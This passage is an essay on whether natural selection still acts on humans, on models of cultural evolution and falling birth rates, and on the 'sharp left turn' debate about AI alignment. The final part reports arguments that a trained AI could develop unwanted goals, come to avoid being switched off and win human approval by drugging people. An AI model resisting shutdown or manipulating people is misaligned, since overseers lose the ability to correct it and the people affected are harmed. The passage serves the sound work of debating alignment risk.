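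The objection succeeds against the claim that fitness is falling now, but more people would still need treatment and would be in danger if they lost access to it. By Lynch's own formula, though, an allele whose disadvantage falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes about 700 generations, or 20,000 years, to get halfway to its new frequency, and nobody can say what medicine will be like by then. Nor has anyone measured the build-up of harmful mutations directly. *Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation are best studied empirically* criticises the literature for consisting mostly of editorials and rough calculations, and its authors knew of no study that compared the number of harmful mutations in successive generations of one population.

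### Selection on the number of children

Even if medicine prevented every early death, people would still have different numbers of children. In 1958 Crow proposed an index of how much room this leaves for selection:

*I* = *d* / (1 − *d*) + *V* / (1 − *d*)

Here *d* is the share of children who die before adulthood, and *V* is the variance in adults' number of children divided by the square of the average. The first term comes from deaths and the second from differences in family size.

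If half of all children die and adults have five children on average, with a variance of five, *V* is 0.2 and *I* is 1.4, with 1.0 from deaths and 0.4 from family size. If only 1 per cent of children die and adults have two on average, with a variance of two, *V* rises to 0.5, because one extra child is a 50 per cent increase for parents of two but only 20 per cent for parents of five. Lower child mortality has reduced the index, and so the room for selection, by almost two thirds, to about 0.5, and nearly all of what remains comes from family size.

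The index is an upper limit, since many differences in family size result from luck or choice and have little to do with genes. It would fall to nearly zero if all adults had exactly two children. Lynch notes that middle-class families in rich countries tend towards this, and that fruit flies declined by 0.2 to 2 per cent per generation when experimenters equalised their family sizes. Medicine can also relax selection on fertility itself through assisted reproduction, which had produced over eight million babies by 2022. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* predicts a fast rise in inherited infertility as a result, but its model assumes that all the relevant mutations are recessive and relies on rough guesses about how often they arise.

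To find out whether selection has stopped, researchers compare people's traits with their number of children. In *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population*, Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2009) did this for about 2,200 women who had finished having children and were part of the Framingham Heart Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1948. Selection favoured women who were slightly shorter and stouter, had lower cholesterol and blood pressure, had their first child earlier and reached menopause later. The predicted changes are small. Over ten generations, the average woman would become about 2 cm shorter, have her first child about five months earlier and reach menopause about ten months later.

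These are forecasts from the breeder's equation, not observed genetic changes. In 2011, Emmanuel Milot and colleagues found better evidence of an actual response in church records from Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec. Women who started families earlier had more children, and over 140 years the average age at first birth fell by three or four years. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes the fall as a response to natural selection. Better food or a change in marriage customs could also have lowered the age, so Milot and colleagues used family trees to estimate the inherited part. They concluded that much of the change was genetic and that drift was unlikely to explain it. But the islanders had large families and little birth control, so the result is better evidence about selection before modern contraception than after it.

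DNA allows a more direct test in recent populations. In 2016 the economist Jonathan Beauchamp compared polygenic scores with numbers of children among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. People with higher scores for schooling had fewer children, a difference large enough to reduce expected schooling by about six weeks per generation. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues found the same pattern in 109,120 Icelanders. It remained after they adjusted for how long people had spent in education, so time spent studying doesn't fully explain it. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

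That is more than ten times as fast as the average rise that Akbari and colleagues found in West Eurasia since farming began, although rates measured over short periods usually look faster, as they did for artefacts and animals. Selection has clearly not stopped. It still acts on alleles associated with behaviour, though here too it isn't clear which traits it favours.

Cultural change is far larger over the same period. Average schooling rose by years in the twentieth century while selection favoured slightly less of it. *Are we still evolving?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) notes that the average height of Japanese people has also risen, by more than 11 cm since 1900, because of better food and medical care. That is more than five times the change that the Framingham study predicts over ten generations, and in the opposite direction.

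## Culture as a selection process of its own

Schooling spread in the twentieth century while natural selection worked slightly against it. Its spread is an example of cultural selection, in which some cultural variants spread more than others because people learn, keep or pass them on more often. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book and Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) describe this process with equations much like those for genes. People do things in different ways and learn those ways from one another. They can't adopt every way at once (a field, for example, takes only one main crop at a time), so some practices become common at the expense of others.

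### Whom people copy

If everyone copied one person chosen at random, a practice's share of the population would change only by chance. Learning biases make the change systematic. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, distinguishes three:

- **Content bias.** People judge the practice itself. Someone tries two fish traps and keeps the one that catches more.
- **Context bias.** People copy those who are successful or respected. This saves them from working out why the best fisher catches so much, but they may copy the lucky hat along with the trap.
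- **Frequency-dependent bias.** People adopt a practice because it is common (conformity) or because it is rare.

Suppose each learner watches three people chosen at random and does what most of them do. If a share *c* of the population follows a practice, the share among the learners is

*c′* = *c*²(3 − 2*c*)

When people conform to the majority, a practice followed by 30 per cent of them falls to 22 per cent in one round of learning, and one followed by 60 per cent rises to 65. Whatever its merits, a practice tends to disappear if it starts below half and to take over if it starts above. Conformity therefore keeps neighbouring groups different from each other, and they can then compete as groups.

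Like Heyes, Scott-Phillips (2022) questions Boyd and Richerson's view that natural selection shaped these biases, arguing that people can be prone to copy in a certain way without having evolved to do so.

### How a practice that reduces family size can spread

Suppose that people who follow some practice have a fraction *k* fewer children than others. A share *v* of all children learn from their parents whether to follow it, and the rest learn from an adult outside the family. Followers are *T* times as likely as other adults to be the one a child copies. Treating each child as having one parent, the practice's share in the next generation is

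*c′* = *v* × *c*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *ck*) + (1 − *v*) × *cT* / (1 − *c* + *cT*)

The first term covers children who learn at home and the second covers those who learn elsewhere. While the practice is rare, both denominators are close to 1, so each generation multiplies *c* by *v*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *v*)*T*. The practice spreads if this is more than 1, which means that

(1 − *v*)(*T* − 1) > *vk*

The left side is what the practice gains because its followers teach more of other people's children, and the right side is what it loses because they have fewer children of their own.

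If followers of a practice have three children where others have five, *k* is 0.4. When 80 per cent of children learn from their parents, the practice spreads only if the remaining children are more than 2.6 times as likely to copy a follower as a non-follower. The threshold falls to 1.4 times when half of children learn from their parents. When all of them do, the practice can't spread, however much people admire its followers.

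With *v* at 0.5 and *T* at 2, a practice that starts at 1 per cent reaches 11 per cent after ten generations and 41 per cent after twenty. It levels off at 75 per cent because followers gain little from being popular teachers once most teachers are followers, while non-followers still have larger families. Real practices can spread much faster because adults also learn from one another.

Richerson and Boyd argue that modern careers create these conditions. Most people can become parents, but only one person at a time can run a company, so people who put off having children have an advantage in competing for such posts. Those who succeed are visible to many others. Colleran adds the example of teachers, who encourage other people's children to value education and are examples of what it leads to.

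### Genes, culture or both in control

In their 1981 book *Genes, Mind, and Culture*, Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson built a theory on Wilson's idea that genes hold culture on a leash. They argued that people inherit "epigenetic rules", dispositions that make some practices easier or more attractive to learn than others.

A rival view holds that genes and culture shape each other. Boyd and Richerson, in *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, praise the middle ground between complete genetic and complete cultural determinism. Buskes argues that culture can't simply be subordinate to genes if practices such as dairying changed those genes.

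In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that people copy. He argued that a meme can spread simply because it is good at getting copied, even if it doesn't help the people who copy it. *Modeling the Evolution of Gene-Culture Divergence* (Marriott and Chebib, 2016) gives the example of Catholic priests, who swear an oath of celibacy because their culture rewards them for it. Celibacy can last among priests because other people's families supply the recruits. The Shakers, a sect that asked all its members to be celibate, had no children of their own to teach and depended on converts.

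These views differ most over practices that spread well but reduce the number of children people have. If genes keep culture on a short leash, such practices should be rare or soon disappear. If Dawkins is right, they could last as long as there are new people to adopt them. In *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (2014), El Mouden, André and colleagues argue that cultural selection maximises cultural fitness, roughly how much influence someone has on what others learn. People can have high cultural fitness without having more surviving children. Where a practice raises cultural fitness but leaves people with fewer surviving children, natural selection should favour those who are less susceptible to it. Genes and culture then evolve in opposition, each changing in response to the other.

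### Rogers' paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used an imaginary species, the "snerdwump", to show that natural selection can produce the ability to copy even if copying does not make people fitter on average.

Snerdwumps live in an environment with two possible states, each of which suits a different behaviour. The right behaviour adds *b* to an individual's fitness and the wrong one subtracts *b*. In each generation there is a probability *u* that the environment is reset to one of the two states at random. Some snerdwumps always work out the right behaviour for themselves, at a cost. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which is free here. If *x* is the share of copiers, a copier gains on average

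*b*(1 − *x*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *x*(1 − *u*))

Every copied behaviour began with someone who worked it out. The more copiers there are, the longer ago that happened, and the more likely it is that the environment has changed since.

Suppose *u* is 0.1 and working things out uses up half the benefit, so individual learners gain 0.5*b*. The first copier gains 0.9*b*, and copying spreads. By the time 89 per cent of snerdwumps are copiers, their gain has fallen to 0.5*b* and copying stops spreading, which leaves the average snerdwump no fitter than before anyone copied.

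The model also gives a measure of how long the leash is. Rogers calculated the correlation between what snerdwumps do and what suits their environment:

*r* = efficiency of individual learning / efficiency of copying

Efficiency is the share of the possible benefit that remains after costs and, for copying, allowing for a reset since the previous generation. Here *r* is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, so the environment accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Rogers suggests that *r* should be high for choosing which foods to gather, because availability changes quickly and makes tradition unreliable. He expects it to be low for hunting techniques, which are hard to work out alone and slow to go out of date. A theory that ignores culture could therefore work well for one part of a people's life and badly for another.

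The human population has grown enormously with culture, so the model must leave out something important. Rogers lists several possible omissions. Learners might copy successful individuals more, prefer useful behaviours, or improve what they copy so that knowledge builds up. They might also choose between copying and working things out for themselves according to how good their information is.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda developed this last possibility in *Critical social learning* (2007). Their critical learners copy first and work things out only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In the snerdwump example, only 5 per cent of critical learners would have to work anything out in an average generation, because half of all resets leave the environment as it was. If all snerdwumps learned this way, they would gain 0.975*b* on average, nearly twice as much as individual learners.

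Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, tested such strategies on a grid of 6,400 simulated individuals. When individuals copied only their neighbours, simple copying could spread even though it made the population less fit than one without copying. Critical learning could solve this problem too, but in some conditions random copying still won. Critical learners must also be able to tell whether a practice works. It is easy to tell whether a fish trap works, but the effect of family size on the number of one's descendants takes generations to appear.

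### Whether people copy ideas or rebuild them

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that people rarely copy ideas. They see or hear what someone else does or says and reconstruct the idea from their own memory, assumptions and aims. Someone who retells a story rarely repeats it word for word, and many tellers may change it in the same direction.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains why this matters using the Price equation, which divides any change in an average into two parts. For songs, it can be written

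change in average = cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + *D*

where *z* is the complexity of a singer's songs, *w* is the number of people who learn from that singer and *W* is the average of *w*. The covariance is positive if singers of complex songs attract more learners. *D* is the average difference between a learner's songs and those of the people they learned from. If average complexity is 50, the singers people choose to learn from average 52 and learners simplify by 5, the new average is 47. Songs have become simpler even though selection favoured complex ones.

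Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations under three conditions. In the first, learners preferred simple songs. In the second, they chose singers at random but simplified what they heard. In the third, they preferred complex songs but simplified them even more. The songs became simpler at almost the same rate in all three, so a steady trend in culture is poor evidence of cultural selection. In genetics, *D*, the change introduced during copying, is usually close to zero because cells copy DNA regardless of what it encodes.

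This also makes it harder to say how far genes control culture. If people reshape what they learn because of dispositions that natural selection gave them, genes can guide culture without any practice outcompeting another. But what people have already learned must reshape ideas too, as when a trained musician corrects a tune. Nettle, one of El Mouden's co-authors, also doubts that cultural fitness can always be measured. When two people argue and change each other's minds several times, each is both teacher and learner, so there is no clear way to count whom each has influenced.

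### The fall in birth rates

Over the past 200 years, or about seven generations, people in very different societies have begun to limit their families to around two children or fewer. This is a very direct conflict between culture and fitness, and it is much easier to measure than the influence of a song, because demographers can count children.

Several cultural explanations could all be true. People may copy the small families of those with high status. Lesley Newson and colleagues propose that relatives give slightly more encouragement to have children than friends and colleagues do, so people get less of it when they move away and have fewer relatives around them. Schools may matter more for exposing children to adults outside the family, which reduces *v*, than for what they teach. In a model by Jeremy Kendal and colleagues, a preference for small families spread despite strong natural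 selection against it, as long as people learned a lot from their peers and conformed little to the old norm.

Wealth alone doesn't make people have fewer children. *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes Richerson and Boyd's observation that the Amish and the Hutterites, both Anabaptist groups, have kept large families despite substantial wealth. Richerson and Boyd attribute this to customs that block the spread of outside ideas.

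Economic explanations are harder to dismiss. Where good jobs require long schooling, each child costs more to raise and parents lose more income by staying at home. Parents might then decide on their own to have small families, or copy successful neighbours because the neighbours' choice makes sense. Colleran points out that economic and cultural explanations often predict the same behaviour. Most cultural models also assume that high-status people have fewer children, which is part of what needs explaining.

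Small families might still increase fitness in the long run if the children did so well that they left more descendants. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this by following the descendants of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. The descendants of people with small families were better off, but there were fewer of them. Colleran knows of no evidence that small families ever catch up in number of descendants. The fall in birth rates is therefore strong evidence that a cultural change can reduce fitness for several generations, whether people adopted it by imitation or by calculation.

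### Whether selection will bring large families back

Some people have large families even when most of their neighbours don't. If their children tend to do the same, these families will make up a growing share of the population and birth rates will recover. In one Danish group born in 1968–69, the 8.8 per cent who had at least four siblings had 15.1 per cent of the children born to the group by the end of 1994, although part of the difference may be because they started having children younger.

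Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added heritable fertility to a world population forecast. They used the breeder's equation with a heritability of 0.3 and generations of 30 years. They assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution with an average of *f*, so the average child grows up in a family of *f* + 1 children, because large families contribute more children. The selection differential is therefore always one child, and birth rates rise by 0.3 children per woman per generation. Their model gives a world average of 2.21 children per woman at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 in a forecast without heritability.

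The rate of recovery depends on how strongly children resemble their parents. The table shows how long recovery would take if nothing else changed.

| Rise per generation | Basis | From 1.5 to 2.1 children | From 2 to 5 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Collins and Page's heritability | 60 years | 300 years |
| 0.21 | Daughters' extra children per extra child of their mothers, in a 1930 study | 90 years | 430 years |
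| 0.1 | A weaker resemblance, for comparison | 180 years | 900 years |

An average of 2.1 children per woman keeps a population's size steady. The last column shows how long selection would take to reverse a fall from five to two, like Italy's. Even the slowest of these recoveries would be faster than most selective sweeps, because selection acts directly on the number of children and through many alleles at once. But they are still slow compared with social change. By the United Nations' estimate, the world average fell from 2.52 in 2010–15 to about 2.25 in 2024. That drop took about twelve years and is nearly as large as the rise selection would produce in thirty years at the fastest rate in the table.

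These rates also assume that the resemblance between parents and children lasts, but it varies with circumstances. Among Danish women, the heritability of family size was close to zero before birth rates fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling, perhaps because inherited differences in how much people want children matter more once they can choose. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after adjusting for social background, the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Studies of other rich countries mostly found that the link had stayed the same or become stronger.

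Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014), modelled a recovery in birth rates that doesn't require genes. People get a preference for large or small families from their parents, but they can adopt a small-family way of life only after seeing someone else live that way. This way of life spreads quickly among those who already prefer small families. Families that resist it have more children than those that adopt it, and birth rates recover. In a second version, children resemble their parents less closely and new ways of life keep appearing, some of which attract people who had resisted the earlier ones, so birth rates can stay low.

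Collins and Page assume that no such new way of life appears. They argue that modern contraception and women's employment have already had most of their effect on fertility, so any further fall would need a new kind of cause that also affected people who had kept having children despite the old ones. A group with large families must also keep its children committed to having them. Unless outsiders join, a group that averages four children per couple grows only if more than half of those children go on to have equally large families.

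Birth rates would recover too late to prevent a large fall in population. Geruso and Spears (2023) note that demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking within the lifetimes of today's children. In a country that starts at 1.5 children per woman, births per generation would fall by about 40 per cent before the birth rate returned to 2.1 if it recovered at the fastest pace in the table, and by about two thirds at the slowest.

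## The AI argument from human evolution, and what each side assumes about culture

Contraception is a standard example in arguments about AI as well as in studies of birth rates. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, but their descendants used their intelligence to invent contraception, which let them have sex without having children. Some researchers expect AI training to go wrong in a similar way. It could produce the abilities developers want along with unwanted goals.

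### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some team will eventually train an AI that masters subjects far from anything in its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need specific training in its most impressive skills, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for better rocket engineers. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn" and expects the AI's alignment to fail at the same time. For example, methods that had taught it to accept being switched off would stop working.

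The reason is that training affects an AI's abilities and goals differently. Many kinds of training reward accurate thinking, because false beliefs lead to failure in any subject. Nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards those of its developers, since accurate thinking helps with almost any goal. So does avoiding being switched off. Soares compares this with human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because they enjoyed it, which was enough to leave descendants. When humans became able to reason about genes, they did not start eating and mating in order to spread them.

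Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, repeat the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes their example of sucralose. Selection favoured people who liked sugar because sugary food contained energy, and people later invented a sweetener that contains none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers, like evolution, shape goals only indirectly. Developers can reward an AI for answers that people approve of, but they can't directly give it a wish to help. With more power than it had in training, such an AI might get approval by drugging people.

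The argument relies on these premises:

- Natural selection consistently favoured fitness.
- It gave people drives that usually increased fitness, such as hunger, instead of the aim of increasing it.
- Human abilities then rose sharply, far beyond anything that selection had tested.
- Human goals did not change to match, so behaviour moved away from what selection favours.
- AI training resembles natural selection closely enough for the same thing to happen again.

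Soares argues that AIs would not have to redesign themselves to surpass humans, since humans overtook other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains. He mentions the objection that humans succeeded because of culture, but chooses not to argue the point.

### Learning that died with the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope developed that objection a year later. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope agrees that human abilities rose sharply but attributes the rise to a peculiarity of evolution. Natural selection, the outer optimiser, changes a species' genes slightly each generation, while each brain, an inner optimiser, learns throughout life. According to Pope, other animals lose everything they have learned when they die, but humans pass some of what they learn on, so each generation has better material to learn from than the last.

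On this account, brains had always learned much faster than selection could change genes, and culture kept what they learned from being lost. AI developers have no such loss to prevent, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small learners that they soon delete. Pope argues that to repeat human history, developers would have to create a learner inside the training process, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the process around it, and let it run "without any supervision, limits or interventions from the outer optimizer". He compares evolution to a carmaker that used landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers would learn almost nothing from its exploding cars.

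Developers do train each new AI from scratch, as Pope concedes, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. Suppose each uses *r* times as much as its predecessor. All the earlier models together then used

1/*r* + 1/*r*² + 1/*r*³ + … = 1/(*r* − 1)

times as much as the newest. If *r* is 10, reusing all of that earlier training perfectly would add only 11 per cent. If *r* is 3, it would add 50 per cent. A human generation, in contrast, does roughly as much learning per person as the one before, so the accumulated learning of a thousand generations could be worth up to a thousand times that of one.

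Pope also denies that contraception shows what happens when a trained mind meets new conditions. Pope argues that each child's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are more like separate training runs on different data than like one trained mind moved from the Stone Age to the modern world. Henrich (2023) gives this some support, arguing that over hundreds of thousands or even millions of years, humans came to depend on culture for motivations as well as knowledge and skills.

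But this is not very reassuring about AI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that new AIs will also learn from new data, using new methods. If a learner's goals depend so heavily on those details, developers have more ways to get the goals wrong. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he also questions why the inner learner would need billions of times as much optimisation, since it would only have to be better than the outer process at whatever mattered.

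### What the factor of 100,000 compares

Pope supports the rebuttal with an estimate of how much faster culture is than genetic evolution. A brain that makes two updates per second for 20 years makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates, which Pope gives as about 1.2 billion. Natural selection makes one update in the same time. If only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns becomes part of lasting culture, that still leaves about 120,000 updates for every one by selection. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast.

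That result depends directly on the fraction of updates that last, which Pope assumes rather than measures. The fraction should also include only new knowledge. A child who learns to speak makes an enormous number of updates but adds nothing to what the community knows. If one update in ten million became lasting new knowledge, culture would advance 120 times as fast as selection. At one in a billion, they would advance at about the same speed.

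The two kinds of update also differ in size. One generation of selection can change the frequencies of many alleles across a population, while one brain update slightly adjusts what one person knows. Comparing the amount of information added is therefore better than counting updates, though still rough. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that natural selection could add only a handful of bits per generation to the genes of human ancestors. If it added five, culture would have to add 500,000 bits of lasting knowledge per generation to be 100,000 times as fast. That is about 60 kilobytes, or 10,000 words of plain text.

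Scientists now publish far more than 10,000 words of new knowledge every day. But between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, over some 43,000 generations, toolmakers added only about three steps to the making of their most complex stone tools. They no doubt learned other things that left no trace, but 10,000 words of new knowledge in every generation would have been hard to miss. The ratio must have varied enormously, so a single figure can't describe both *Homo erectus* and modern science. Perreault's measurements of artefacts suggest a ratio of roughly 40 per generation, but they don't settle the matter either, because the size of a pot is a poor measure of how much its maker knew.

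Even if the ratio of 100,000 is correct, it would not show that genes failed to respond to culture. Herders can keep drinking milk for thousands of years, long enough for selection to act, while people around them invent writing, money and gunpowder.

### Whether passing on knowledge was the missing step

In another reply to Pope, in 2023, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that animals had found ways around the genetic bottleneck long before humans existed. Young animals imitate their parents, acquire microbes from them, and live in burrows or behind dams that earlier generations built. Monkeys have many neurons that respond both when they make a movement and when they see another animal make it, which suggests they have plenty of capacity for imitation. Kulveit asks why animals had realised so few of the benefits of passing on learning if it was so valuable and they already had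 the means.

Some of these examples are weak, because microbes don't transmit learned information and young beavers don't learn how to build a dam from an existing one. The general point is better supported, since many animals learn from one another without developing cumulative culture.

Kulveit suggests that culture was a new search process that ran across many brains at once and continued after they died. Through it, people discovered fire and developed symbolic language and specialised trades. On this view, people might have had enough capacity to transmit knowledge long before they acquired the particular piece of culture that started the process, so progress could have been sudden even if brains improved gradually.

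Gradual improvement could also have sudden results by crossing a threshold. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, a modest improvement in individuals' copying accuracy could determine whether a group's knowledge accumulated at all. Pope accepts that culture removed a bottleneck suddenly, but treats the smooth improvement of individual brains as the better guide to AI. If AI systems that learn from one another have a similar threshold, researchers who study one system at a time could miss it.

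Kulveit also warns that roughly ten thousand generations of genetic evolution in a world shaped by culture have obscured what started the process. Human children absorb far more from others than young chimpanzees do, but this could be a result of culture rather than its original cause, just as a chihuahua's loyalty doesn't explain why people first domesticated wolves. Ten thousand generations is about 280,000 years, and stone tools go back more than ten times as far, which makes the cause even harder to recover. Pope's conclusion that we can learn nothing about AI from evolution depends on knowing what caused the human rise, and Kulveit argues that nobody knows this well enough.

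Mowshowitz thinks evolution would be evidence even if its mechanism were clear. In his view, it would have been somewhat reassuring about AI if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people had consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible, so what happened instead should be somewhat worrying. One reply in the comments on his post is that AI research already shows that stronger optimisation brings more progress. This principle predicts a sharp rise in human history, where culture suddenly made optimisation much more effective, but for AI it predicts only that existing trends will continue. The reply works if the principle captures everything important about the human case, which Kulveit doubts.

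The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes an intermediate position in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He agrees that natural selection is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope explains only part of cultural progress. People have to produce and pass on ideas, select the better ones, and build on those. Mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense, discard the rest, and work from what remains.

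In January 2025, Byrnes judged that the AI models then publicly available could pass on ideas but could hardly do the rest without people. The distinction also helps explain human history, because accurate copying preserves mistakes and discoveries alike unless people select among them.

Byrnes also proposes an analogy to replace the evolutionary one. In it, an imaginary designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago, giving them a brain that learns, along with drives such as hunger, pain and a liking for sweet food. Ev tests them in Africa, finds that they reproduce well, and leaves. Returning today to find ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception, Ev would be surprised by what people want, despite having chosen all their drives. Ev represents AI developers, and a human lifetime of learning represents an AI's training.

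Ev is away for 100,000 years, or about 3,600 generations, which is long enough for an allele with an advantage of only 0.26 per cent to rise from 1 to 99 per cent frequency. The story nevertheless assumes that no appreciable evolution happens in that time. This hardly affects Byrnes's claims about abilities, because no plausible genetic change explains the difference between stone tools and nuclear weapons. It matters more for goals, because selection had time to adjust people's drives to the conditions that culture created, so modern motives may not be the ones that Ev installed.

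### Whether AI training wastes anything similar

Pope's claim that AI has no comparable waste is easier to defend for training than for use. Kulveit gives the example of explaining something new to OpenAI's GPT-4, which no longer has that information in a new conversation. The sum based on *r* counts the computing power that developers use for training, so it leaves out anything that models work out in use and then lose. A way for AIs to keep and share those results would resemble the beginning of cumulative culture. Nobody can infer the size of the gain from human history, because models in use may mostly reproduce results that other models already have.

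Pope allows that progress could be rapid if AIs contribute to AI research or collect their own training data, for example by running biology experiments. Pope expects neither route to be as abrupt as the human rise, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Pope adds that developers could study early versions. Mowshowitz replies that both routes closely resemble culture, since learners would be improving the material from which later learners learn. Mowshowitz also argues that if an AI could do a human researcher's job, many copies working at machine speed might accelerate research by orders of magnitude.

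### The premises in three periods

Both sides tend to treat the human rise as one event. But the achievements Soares uses to show how far humans outperform other animals, such as flying faster, higher and with more cargo, depend on machines from roughly the last ten generations, long after human brains reached about their present size. A comment on Pope's essay makes a related point, that humans pulled away from other hominins and farming societies later pulled away from other human groups. If passing on knowledge explains the first change, something else has to explain why the second came so much later.

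The table compares the main claims about human history with the evidence from each period. Each claim corresponds to a different meaning of escape.

| Claim | Meaning of escape | Before farming | Farming to about 1750 | Since about 1750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture outran genetic change | Genes responded too slowly | Mostly false | True of brief practices, false of some lasting ones | True |
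| Selection did not intervene | Culture removed the selection | False | False | False overall, though medicine weakened some of it |
| The brain changed little | Traits that steer culture stayed the same | False | Unsettled | Probably true |
| Behaviour came apart from fitness | Cultural variants spread by their own selection | Little evidence | True of some groups, such as celibate priests | True where birth rates fell sharply |

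Pope writes that "Evolution made very few modifications to the human brain's architecture" while culture was transforming human abilities. Whether this is true depends on when the transformation began. Complex stone tools suggest that knowledge was accumulating by about 600,000 years ago, and roughly a fifth of the increase in brain size since *Homo habilis* came after that. The claim is more plausible if the transformation began with farming, because brain size has not clearly changed since then. But ancient DNA shows that alleles associated with behaviour did change in frequency over that period, though nobody knows which of their effects selection favoured.

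Pope also says that steady improvements in the brain "didn't matter much" until culture could accumulate. But they must have mattered to survival or reproduction, or selection would not have kept enlarging an organ that uses so much energy. Pope may mean only that the improvements did not produce an explosion of technology, which is true. Still, more than 20,000 generations passed between the first signs of cumulative culture and the first machines, so saving each generation's learning can't have been the only missing step.

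A contributor to the online discussion *Are humans misaligned with evolution* argues more narrowly that the brain's reward system has not changed much recently and that culture has evolved to exploit, cooperate with and control it. This could be true even if selection changed other parts of the brain. It would support both Pope's argument, which requires culture to have caused most of the change, and Soares's, which requires people to have kept drives that suited an earlier world. But there is little evidence for it, since polygenic scores for schooling or schizophrenia don't measure what people find rewarding.

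Yudkowsky and Soares's argument allows for some change in human motives. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to the book, traces friendship to a need for allies in tribal life and argues that such values depended on how sophisticated brains were when the need arose. Selection could have shaped those values while culture was already important. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that people's power to change their surroundings later grew faster than selection could adjust what they wanted.

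That did happen after 1750. Genes had almost no time to respond, and birth rates fell in many societies. The best evidence for the argument therefore comes from about ten generations out of more than 100,000. For most of that history, culture changed slowly enough for selection to follow, and there is little evidence that culture led people to have fewer surviving children than they could have had.

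### Feedback that worked or feedback that failed

Pope's phrase about the absence of supervision is partly accurate, because natural selection does not correct people while they are learning a habit that will leave them childless. But people had already evolved pain, hunger and disgust, which do correct them as they learn. Selection also acts afterwards, because people with few surviving children leave fewer copies of their alleles. This is like adjusting an AI's reward system between training runs. It continued through all three periods, so the inner learner never ran entirely without limits.

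One interpretation is that the feedback worked. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans are a triumph by evolution's standard, more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If intelligence regularly made species lose interest in reproducing, we should find ruins left by intelligent species that died out. Cannell thinks the brain's safeguards evolved along with its new abilities. If those safeguards began to fail too often, alleles that made people consciously want descendants would become more common.

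Critics in the comments reply that Cannell is wrong to use population size as the measure. Selection changes an allele's share of the population, and the formula for *p′* has no term for the population's size. Suppose an allele gives its carriers slightly more children than non-carriers but reduces everyone's number of children as it spreads. Selection would make it universal while the population shrank. A large population therefore doesn't show that people behave as selection favours, and many people in rich countries could raise more children than they do. Cannell answers that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable one.

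That answer somewhat weakens predictions of total failure, but it doesn't show that people kept the goals that selection would favour. Human numbers grew because farming and medicine kept more children alive. People had their own reasons for wanting both, and the same people then used contraception. Similarly, a method of training AI could look successful for a long time if the AI's goals happened to match its developers' goals.

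Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Reproductive fitness has always constrained culture, and celibate religious communities, for example, stayed small. But this constraint weakened once culture began to change quickly, and many more people now live in societies with very low birth rates. On this reading, humans are a case in which the outer optimiser did intervene and still lost control.

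Which reading is right depends partly on the timescale. Selection may eventually reverse the fall in birth rates, but only after several generations have behaved differently. For AI, the important question is how much a system can change between corrections. Developers can correct an AI far more often than once every 28 years, but it might also change much faster than a human society.

Developers can also choose what to reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book that was online by January 2026, argues that this makes training less like natural selection and more like breeding dogs. Breeders produced dogs that rarely attack people by selecting for the behaviour they wanted. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts an AI's internal numbers to improve its answers, makes more precise changes than breeding can. The essay concedes that a dog's kind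 of friendliness might not be safe in something much more intelligent, because superintelligent dogs could decide to replace their owners with better ones.

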